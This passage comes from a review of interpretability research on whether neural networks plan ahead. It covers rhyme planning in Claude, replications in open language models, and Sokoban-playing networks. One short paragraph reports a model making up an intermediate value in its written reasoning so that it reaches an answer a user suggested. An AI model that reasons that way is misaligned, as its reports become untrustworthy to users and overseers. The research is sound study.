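Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break cut its probability at the end of the line from 81% to 2%, even though six words separated the two positions. The log odds fell by about 5.3, compared with an average drop of 1.88 for the strongest patch in Leela. The two figures are not directly comparable, because patching inserts activations from a real board, while suppression at ten times the normal strength pushes the features to values they never normally take.

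Without the rhyming-sound features, the model still chose an animal that could be starving, but its name didn't rhyme. Meaning and rhyme therefore seem to affect the final choice partly through separate routes. In the free lines, the model instead used words such as "blabber" and "grabber", which repeat the "grab" in "grab it".

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The graph for "like" contains the same "rabbit" features, which activate features for comparisons that end in a noun. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". One set of features affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, the two effects that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires.

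The results for "green" also suggest that the model chooses earlier words to suit the line's ending. When the line was already fixed up to "starving", the three most likely endings all finished with "green", but their combined probability was only 41%, and two of them needed a noun before "green". When the model could write the whole line, 73% of lines ended in "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The rate probably rose because the model could prepare for the word, though the strengths of the interventions also differed.

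The changes may have affected more than the plan. The sample lines from the two tests that suppressed both words begin with a lower-case letter, while the unchanged model's lines begin with a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also report the model working backwards on a maths problem. A user had suggested an answer, and in its written reasoning the model made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. The model did not have to choose the target answer itself, so this case is evidence only of backward planning.

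### Other positions and other poems

The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected "green" at each position in turn. The probability of "green" rose only when they intervened at the line break. If the "green" feature simply pushed the model to write "green", the intervention should have worked at least as well at the last token.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, divides this result into three claims: a single position matters, that position is the line break, and the model stores a plan there. The first claim alone would also fit improvisation, because changing the token just before the rhyme could directly change the next word. In Claude, the position that matters comes several tokens earlier and the candidate words are active there, which supports all three claims. However, the position test used only one poem, and Jacopin notes that the study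 does not report the intervention's strength. He did not find the same effect at the line break in open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

The team also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Lines rarely end in either word by chance, so the intervention works beyond the carrot couplet. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the injected features produced lines ending in "verdant green" and "a lone white rabbit".

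One line that the researchers list as a success ends with "a timid hare" rather than "rabbit". The feature may therefore represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word, but one example is weak evidence.

The 70% measures how often an artificial plan controls a line. The researchers separately examined the share of poems in which the model plans by itself.

### How much the method captures

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that the transcoder may have no features for the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Either could explain why they found no such features, so half is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude 3.5 Haiku plans.

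The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as successes and a biased sample of the model's behaviour. Even these examples account for only a small part of what the model computes. *What's the Plan?*, which applies simpler tests to rhymes in many models, calls the Claude study qualitative.

The replacement model also limits the conclusions. Computation that the features miss goes into error nodes, leaving part of a graph unexplained. A graph can also be wrong about the original model, because the replacement might compute the same output differently. The output tests reduce this risk for the couplet, since changing the features in Claude itself had the predicted effect on the line.

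Attention leaves a larger gap in the explanation of the rhyme result. Information about "rabbit" has to travel through attention from the line break to the end of the line. The researchers take the attention weights from the original run, so the graph shows that the information arrives but not why the model attends to the line break.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding a single graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. This makes it hard to study enough poems to say when the model plans and when it improvises.

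### Two active words and the question of scoring

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering multiple alternatives. The couplet supports the first three of the five claims: Claude represents a later word, the representation affects what it writes, and it represents a second candidate at the same time. The evidence for the third claim is more direct than in Leela because both candidates are active at one token of one prompt, and suppressing one makes the other the most likely ending. Cruz's results for Leela are averages over groups of puzzles.

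The fourth claim requires scores that depend on the line each ending would lead to, for example on whether a sensible sentence can get from the carrot to "rabbit". The strengths of "rabbit" and "habit" may instead reflect only how likely each word is after such a first line. These two explanations are hard to separate in a language model, since an ending that makes a good line is usually also a likely one.

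The sampled lines give some reason to doubt that the model compares "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and settles on the better one. The couplet ends in "rabbit" when the model takes the most likely token at each step, but only 22% of the sampled lines do, fewer than end in "habit". The choice apparently depends partly on which words happen to come first. Once the line reads "like a starving", the probability of "rabbit" is 81%. However, a model that scored both endings and left the choice open would produce the same mixture.

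Suppressing the "rabbit" features left the "habit" features at 98% of their normal strength. If the network compared the two words directly, suppressing "rabbit" might be expected to strengthen "habit". But the intervention may have prevented that increase, because it limits how features in the affected layers can react. The comparison could also take place later in the line.

In most samples, the model wrote towards the injected word "green", even though it does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model were checking the rhyme at that stage, the check should have counted against "green". Such a check may come earlier, when the rhyming-sound features select the candidates, or the injection may have been too strong for it to matter.

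A better test would change how easily the model can reach a word without changing the word's sound or topic. In the graph, the "rabbit" features help set up a comparison with "like", so researchers could add an instruction that forbids comparisons. If the "rabbit" features at the line break became weaker relative to the "habit" features, the model would probably be taking into account how it could reach each word. If their relative strength stayed the same, the features would more likely reflect only rhyme and topic. The result might still be ambiguous, because the model can reach "rabbit" without a comparison and may have learned in training which endings are common under such instructions.

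### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic returned to planned words in July 2026 with a different method and a newer model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which reads out words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. It extends the logit lens by multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix J before applying the output head, with one such matrix for each layer:

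J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activations at token t in the layer under study, and h_final(t′) is the final activations at the same or a later token. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(t) would change h_final(t′). The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts to find what an activation makes the model likely to write across contexts. Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can detect a word well before the model writes it.

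Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". They then swapped the model's representations of "fight" and "light". For example, an activation with 3 units of "fight" and 0.5 of "light" would have 0.5 of "fight" and 3 of "light" after the swap, with everything else unchanged. The line then ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

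This intervention is gentler than suppression at ten times the normal strength, and it again changed an earlier word as well as the rhyme. But the researchers describe making such swaps at every token, not only at the line break, so the "light" representation could have favoured "morning" directly at the token where the model chose that word. The swap shows that a representation of the later word affects an earlier one, but not where the model stored its plan.

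The evidence for rhymes in this work comes mainly from one couplet. In a larger test on 50 factual prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5. That supports the technique in general but does not measure how often the model plans a rhyme. There is also no sign of a second candidate or a score in the couplet, so the newer work confirms only the first two of the five claims for Sonnet 4.5.

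The team also removed the ten strongest of these word representations at each token across a range of layers, sparing words that the model was about to write. The model's sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the affected skill as writing rhyming poetry. The drop is consistent with the model keeping its planned rhymes in these representations, but the same intervention also damaged summaries and translations, which need no rhyme. It barely affected sentiment classification.

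## Testing word planning in other language models

The evidence for word planning in Claude comes mostly from one couplet, and only Anthropic can look inside the model. Four studies have since tested open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with more examples and with methods that other researchers can repeat. All four test for forward planning, and most also test for backward planning, in which the later word shapes the words leading up to it. Their results differ on how large a model has to be before it plans and on where in the text it keeps the plan.

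### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 such descriptions to models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A model that always wrote "a" would be right in 353 cases (77%) without any planning, so they scored the two articles separately.

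Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" rose smoothly with size and first passed 80% at 14 billion parameters.

When the researchers supplied the right article, the smaller models often gave the intended noun, and models with more than 4 billion parameters did so over 80% of the time. A second task, on verbs, shows the same ability more clearly. The prompt describes 5 dogs, of which 4 left, so the sentence should continue "there is 1". Every model gave the right number after the right verb, but when the smaller ones had to choose the verb, they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number when they reached it, but they did not use it one word earlier to choose the verb.

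To find out what the successful models do differently, Hanna and Ameisen built attribution graphs like those for Claude. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant" that activate other features promoting "an". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where it had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on the "a" cases, probably because models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

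Amplifying the noun features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they have part of the mechanism. When these models fail, they have far fewer active features for the planned noun than when they succeed.

The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" only because the two words have similar directions in the output head. To check this, the researchers amplified the noun features again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and the probability of the correct article fell as often as it rose. The noun features therefore seem to work largely through the separate features for "an".

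The mechanism does not carry over to every language. In a Spanish version of the task, where the model chooses between the articles "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few features for the planned nouns. They also tested Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", but used only ten sentences, which is too few to support much. Swapping in the noun features from another sentence produced that sentence's measure word 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% of the time in the 14-billion-parameter model.

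*What's the Plan?* applies a different version of the article test to 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations on the "whale" questions from those on the "elephant" questions. They then added the difference to the activations at one token near the end of a new question.

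In all 23 models, steering changed both the noun in the answer and the article before it. A model that would have answered "a whale" became more likely to write "an" and then "elephant". When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other raised that noun's frequency only part of the way to its normal level. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer.

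The difference between "an elephant" questions and "a whale" questions may contain the article as well as the animal, so adding it could change the article directly. An experiment on Gemma3 27B partly deals with this problem. The model was asked how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and its answer began "Now there". After steering towards "1", the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb.

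But that example was favourable. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" in only 9.4% of samples, about what would result if it did so in 93% of samples for one question and almost none for the other nine.

### Planning and improvisation in one small model

Tests based on the choice between "a" and "an" can detect planning only one word ahead. Nainani and colleagues use a test that can distinguish planning from improvisation at any distance. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, in a base version and a version further trained to follow instructions.

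Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position in a 100-token text would take nearly 42 million tests for each predicted token, which is too slow. The researchers first kept the 20,000 to 30,000 feature activations that best explained the next token. From these they selected the ones that promote some later token, grouped them by the token they promote, and suppressed each group. They then tested the features in each group that passed one at a time to find where the plan first appears.

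Given the carrot line, the instruction-trained model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met the conditions for planning at any point in it. The graph for "habit" contains features for sounds and compulsion, which match "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affect the output only immediately before the model writes the word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvises the rhyme from sound and theme.

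When writing code, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Among 60 short Python problems that the instruction-trained model solves, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one problem, the program has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is at index 1 in Python. The model writes the name of the list and then a comma, which leaves room for an instruction on what to sort by. A feature for "1" is already active at this point. When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted by the wrong element.

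Another of their examples is doubtful. The problem asks for the n-th tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they trace the plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. But all the prompts seem to start with the same introduction, followed by "Write a function to", so "find" would come before the name of the number. If so, the activations at "find" cannot contain a plan for this formula, because the task has not been specified yet. Suppressing the feature may have disturbed something more general about functions or numbers. The test can accept such cases because it does not require a feature to respond to the task.

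The base version solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning that already exists. They selected only problems that the instruction-trained version solves, which biases the comparison in its favour, and the planned problems may be harder than the improvised ones.

The other studies also suggest that instruction training helps, but not on every task. In *What's the Plan?*, the instruction-trained models generally rhymed better than the base models and showed more signs of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better than instruction-trained models at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is". They suggest that the article task resembles ordinary training text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises.

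### Changing the rhyme in advance

For rhymes, *What's the Plan?* uses the same kind of steering as for nouns. The researchers chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per group to compute the steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (mean activations for the new rhyme − mean activations for the old rhyme)

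They added it at one layer and one token at the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. It appeared much less often only in the models that were already the worst at rhyming.

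To test backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. If the middle of a line leads naturally to its rhyme, the model should often find the rhyme without seeing the first line. Every model did this more often than chance. The models also recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as reliably as they recovered the rhyme from ordinary lines. The words in the middle of the line therefore depend on the rhyme, even in the smallest models tested.

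Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical conclusion about Qwen-3. The largest model in this experiment, with 14 billion parameters, wrote a perfect rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. Hanna and Ameisen found features for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line. They reversed and tripled the features for the original sound and strengthened those for a different sound sevenfold. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

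Their test for backward planning was less successful. They removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each line, then let the model complete both while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered wording had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered version, but it produced it equally often from both. In the larger models, steering changed the middle of the line more than random sampling would, but the changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

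The two backward tests measure different things. Suppose the first line ends in "brick" and the researchers steer towards "-ain". *What's the Plan?* removes both the first line and the steering, then tests whether "And stood for years, enduring sun and" leads to "rain". It counts any result above chance as positive, and with 1,000 samples per rhyme it can detect small effects. Hanna and Ameisen's test keeps the steering on, which may push the model towards "rain" whichever wording comes before it and so hide a small benefit of the steered wording. Both results could be correct if models prepare for their rhymes a little but much less than a poet would.

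### Line break or last word

In Claude, candidate rhymes were active at the line break. *What's the Plan?* compares steering at the line break with steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and instruction-trained versions.

The researchers traced the effect in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, head 3 in layer 30 and head 15 in layer 31. Both attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break after it. For the line ending in "brick", the unsteered model preferred "every trick" to "sun and rain" by 2.6, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of their first tokens. Steering reversed this to a preference of 5.48 for "sun and rain". Replacing only the output of the two heads with their output under steering gave a preference of 4.61. The heads therefore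 accounted for

(4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60) = 89%

of the change. In four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. In one of them, replacing the two heads' output was not enough to make the model prefer the steered continuation. The researchers chose these couplets and the places in them where steering had a large effect, so the heads may matter less elsewhere. They also matter little for the question-answering task, which seems to use a different mechanism.

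*Where's the Plan?*, a separate study with a similar title, compares what researchers can decode at a position with what the model uses there. It covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on 1,000 couplets predicted the rhyme word the model would write. In the largest models, they did much better at the line break than at the start of the second line. This advantage grew with model size in all three families, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

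The researchers then patched activations to test whether the models use this information. They took pairs of lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They ran the model on one line, inserted activations from the other at a single token, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the other line's last word. The table gives results for some of the models when the researchers replaced the activations at all layers for that token.

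| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B uses what it stores at the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word changes the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stops working, and patching the line break starts to work. Patching the line break was most effective at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. Replacing the output of any one attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, but five heads in layers 28 and 30 together restored 90% of that figure in a test that isolated the route from the last word. In the other models, later tokens seem to read the rhyme directly from the last word. Each figure comes from only five pairs of lines,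 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the others is too large for the small sample to explain. Steering with many more examples gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

Probes could find information about the rhyme at the line break in both Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, but replacing that information had almost no effect, so a successful probe there was a poor guide to whether the model used what the probe found. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar when they repeated the work of Dong and colleagues, in which a probe predicts from the prompt which animal a story will introduce. They transplanted the activations of the last prompt token from one story to another, at every layer. The animal from the story that supplied the activations appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The model still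 had access to the rest of the prompt, so the animal may depend on information spread over several tokens.

Gemma3 27B is the only model that both studies of positions found to use the line break, though *Where's the Plan?* does not cover Gemma 2. Size does not explain the difference, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break and Llama-3 70B does not. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as one token, while Gemma separates them. But the example lines in *What's the Plan?* end without a comma, and the Qwen and Llama models still did not respond. The cause may be the architecture or training of the Gemma models, but *Where's the Plan?* leaves this open.

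Even in Gemma3 27B, the line break is not the only source later tokens can use. *What's the Plan?* reports that the model still planned and rhymed well when later tokens were blocked from attending to only one of the line break and the last word, but failed when they were blocked from both.

### How large a model has to be

In the table below, forward planning includes any stored information that affects a later word, even if it is only the sound of a rhyme. Backward planning corresponds to the second of the five claims, that a represented future affects the present choice.

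| Parameters | Models | Task | Study | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Gemma-2-2B | Carrot couplet | Nainani and colleagues | No | No |
| 2 billion | Gemma-2-2B | 60 code problems | Nainani and colleagues | In 13 | In 13 |
| 1–32 billion | 23 models | Nouns with "a" or "an" | *What's the Plan?* | Yes | Yes |
| 1–32 billion | 23 models | Rhymes, steered at the last word | *What's the Plan?* | Yes | Above chance |
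| 0.6–1.7 billion | Qwen-3 | Nouns with "a" or "an" | Hanna and Ameisen | Few features | No |
| 4–8 billion | Qwen-3 | Nouns with "a" or "an" | Hanna and Ameisen | Partial | Partial |
| 14 billion | Qwen-3 | Nouns with "a" or "an" | Hanna and Ameisen | Yes | Yes |
| 8–14 billion | Qwen-3 | Rhymes | Hanna and Ameisen | About 40% | No strong sign |
| 27 billion | Gemma-3 | Rhymes, patched at the line break | *Where's the Plan?* | Yes | Not tested |
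| 0.6–70 billion | 13 other models | Rhymes, patched at the line break | *Where's the Plan?* | No | Not tested |

Planning seems to start at 1 billion parameters in *What's the Plan?* and at 14 billion in Hanna and Ameisen's article test, but much of this gap comes from their different criteria. Hanna and Ameisen's figure is the size at which a model reliably writes "an" without help, while the figure in *What's the Plan?* is the size at which an intervention shifts the model's articles in the right direction. A model could respond to the intervention and still usually write the wrong article, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model does when researchers amplify its noun features. The noun questions in *What's the Plan?* are also easy, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models answered correctly.

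Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet, whereas *What's the Plan?* found signs of planning in every model it tested. Nainani and colleagues tested only that poem, and counted the model as planning only if one feature, or a small group promoting the same word, controlled the whole line. *What's the Plan?* steered models with an average of 85 lines, which changes everything that distinguishes two rhymes, including information spread over many features. This method can detect weaker preparation, but it reveals less about what the model has prepared.

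All the studies that compare model sizes find that larger models plan more, at least within a family. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops late because a model has to learn both to represent the later word and to lead up to it, and the second skill differs between tasks. The model may first exhaust simpler ways to improve its predictions. Training on existing text also gives it less reason to plan, because if it fails to predict "an", the text still supplies the word before the next prediction. Models that learn from their own output, as in reinforcement learning, have to continue from any wrong article they produce, so they may gain more from planning.

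### A planned word or a rhyme to satisfy

A model can prepare for a rhyme without choosing a word. After "brick", it might store only the constraint that the next line has to end in "-ick", and choose the word when it gets there. Steering and patching would change the rhyme whether the model had stored a word or only the sound, since they change the constraint.

The evidence from Qwen-3 fits the constraint better. Hanna and Ameisen describe a mechanism in which the model starts the second line of a couplet with little preparation. Near the end of that line, certain features activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the features for the rhyming sound are. The sound then helps select the last word. When the researchers activated the near-the-end features early, models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhymed about two tokens sooner than usual. When the researchers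 suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

Gemma2 9B seems to work similarly in one respect. Its two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they contribute much to the output only at certain tokens, usually late in the line.

Steering at the last word is especially hard to interpret. In the early layers, the activations of "fright" mostly represent the word itself, so replacing them with those of "fear" is almost the same as changing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to this, whether it plans or not. *Where's the Plan?* patched layer 0, 1 or 2 in four of its five examples of successful patching. An effect at the line break is more informative because the model must have moved the information there itself, though that information could be a sound rather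 than a word.

*What's the Plan?* tested whether models plan a particular word or only a rhyme sound. It used first lines that led the model to end the couplet with "night" or with "light", and added the difference in activations at the line break after a line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a model that stores only the sound should not respond. Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhymes did. The larger model may therefore represent something closer to a word, although the added difference might also reflect the subject of the couplets. In Claude, by contrast, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made "habit" the likely ending. The two words rhyme, so a stored sound cannot explain the change.

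Hanna and Ameisen also found traces of word planning over short distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for the final word becomes active a little early and helps set up a phrase such as "in the night". They activated these features while models continued fragments of children's stories. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it. For example, activating the feature for "dream" led to "a recurring dream". The effect depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features, and they are uncertain how general it is.

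Breadcrumbs could also explain these results. A model might store the rhyming sound at the end of the first line because the sound also helps it understand that line. The backward results in *What's the Plan?* are evidence against this as a full explanation, since changing the stored rhyme also changes the middle of the second line to suit the new ending.

### Do any of these models compare words?

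None of the four studies found a model scoring several candidate words. The closest case is from Nainani and colleagues, who found two competing plans in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. For the tetrahedral number, the model's features promoted both "2", which belongs in the correct formula, and a minus sign, which led to the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. The instruction-trained version promoted only "2".

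Two possible futures therefore seem to be active at once, and removing one changes the outcome. But the model chose the wrong formula, so if it compared the two, it did so badly. The researchers report no quantity that depends on whether a formula gives the right answer. The features may just reflect how often each symbol appears in similar code, and the stronger feature may determine the output. The example also relies on the same test that produced the doubtful plan at "find".

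The rhyme experiments could not have detected whether the model compares candidate words, because they measure a sound that many words share. Steering towards "-ight" allows "light", "night" and "bright", and the experiments did not test which of these the model represents before it writes the line, or whether it favours the one that would make the best sentence. In the article test, each description usually has one suitable noun, so there is little to compare. A better test would offer two nouns that need different articles and fit the sentence equally well, then add information that makes one a worse answer. If the model compares them, the features for the worse noun should weaken before it chooses the article.

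## Building and revising a plan: networks that play Sokoban

The experiments on Leela and on language models show that a future the network represents affects its present choice, but they explain little about how the network arrives at that future. Researchers know much more about how networks that play Sokoban form their plans. They can read such a network's plan square by square, and they have identified the parameters that do much of the calculation behind it.

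### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a figure called the agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the agent runs out of moves. The levels in this research have a playable area of 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. Each network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training makes the actions that lead to more points more likely. The networks are "model-free", meaning they have no explicit world model. Each has a policy output and a value output, which estimates the points still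 to come, but no external search uses them.

Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 activations for every square of the board and carries them over from one step to the next. To update a square, a layer combines the activations in the 3 × 3 area around it, using small grids of weights, called kernels, that are the same everywhere on the board. Information therefore travels mostly one square per layer, although the network also feeds a summary of the whole board back into itself. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of computation with the parameters of three.

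### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planning network to cope with new levels, learn from relatively few examples and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, their main network solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for the next best design, a large network without memory. When they increased the number of boxes to as many as seven in the same space, the main network's performance fell by only 3.5%.

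When the agent was made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept computing, its performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A plain recurrent network, whose memory is not laid out like the board, did not improve. Extra time on the same board lets a search go further, but should help little if a network only matches patterns.

The result has other possible explanations. The network starts each level with an empty memory, so the extra steps might just let its activations settle. The choice of levels also matters, because Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a smaller network, with its memory wiped at every step, had failed ten times. This selection probably favours levels on which longer computation helps.

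Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained the same design and examined where the gain comes from. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but more than 16 lowered it slightly. Levels with long solutions benefited most. On levels that the network solved only with extra thinking time, it had put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time, which can block the way for the other boxes.

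The network also seems to have learned to gain thinking time by walking in circles. It had no action for standing still, but it sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network take six thinking steps, about 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, and in at least 60% of levels the network then followed its original route for at least 30 steps. They then trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often these networks stood still instead of circling. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute, though a few may be accidents.

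Thinking time does not show which computation the network performs. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps extending the most promising partial solution. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines more positions. They found no correlation between the two.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside the network. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never". The answers depend on the agent's later moves, so they are not visible on the board.

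They trained linear probes to predict the answers from a single square's 32 activations. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Leela similarly seems to store a future move on the square where the piece will land.

When the probes' outputs are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow during the first steps of a level, some forward from the boxes and some backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the arrows change from a short route to a longer one because the short route is blocked, and in others they swap the targets of two boxes. Bush and colleagues use these changes as their main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they do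 not count how often the changes happen.

In 1,000 levels, they also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gives the network 15 extra rounds, and read the plan after each round. They scored the plan by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the agent's later moves and predicts few that never happen. The score rose over the 15 rounds. However, it measures how well the plan matches what the agent goes on to do, so a bad plan that the agent follows would also score well.

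Among versions of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could read well also solved more extra levels when given time to think. This is consistent with the network using the time to plan, but many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on harder levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. The probe results also support their account of the circles. At the start of a circle, the plan's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not circling. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 at other times.

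### Changing the planned route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent follows the plan that the probes decode. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, in which the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and its vector for moving along the long route at the start of that route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of similar size.

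| Route changed | Layer | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's walk | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's walk | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's walk | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions worked much better than random ones in every layer. However, the random results are averages over five sets of directions whose success rates varied widely. For the agent's walk in layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one random set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way, whatever the disturbance represents. The box result in layer 3 is the most convincing, since random directions almost never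 worked there.

These levels were simple and made for the purpose, but Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the network's next move on difficult levels from the standard collection. Changing the direction of a box push worked in 49.3% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked without creating an obvious dead end. For the agent's walk, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%, so the plan for the boxes has much more influence on what the network does.

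When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan. This looks like evaluation, but they also suggest a simpler explanation. They had changed only one square, and the activations of the other squares still held the old route.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how the network from the 2024 work builds its routes. They studied it one channel at a time. Each of the network's three layers has 32 activations for each square, and a channel is one of these taken across the whole board, so there are 96 channels. Many channels each stand for a single direction. If a "push right" channel is high on a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square.

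| Type of channel | Number | What a high activation on a square usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
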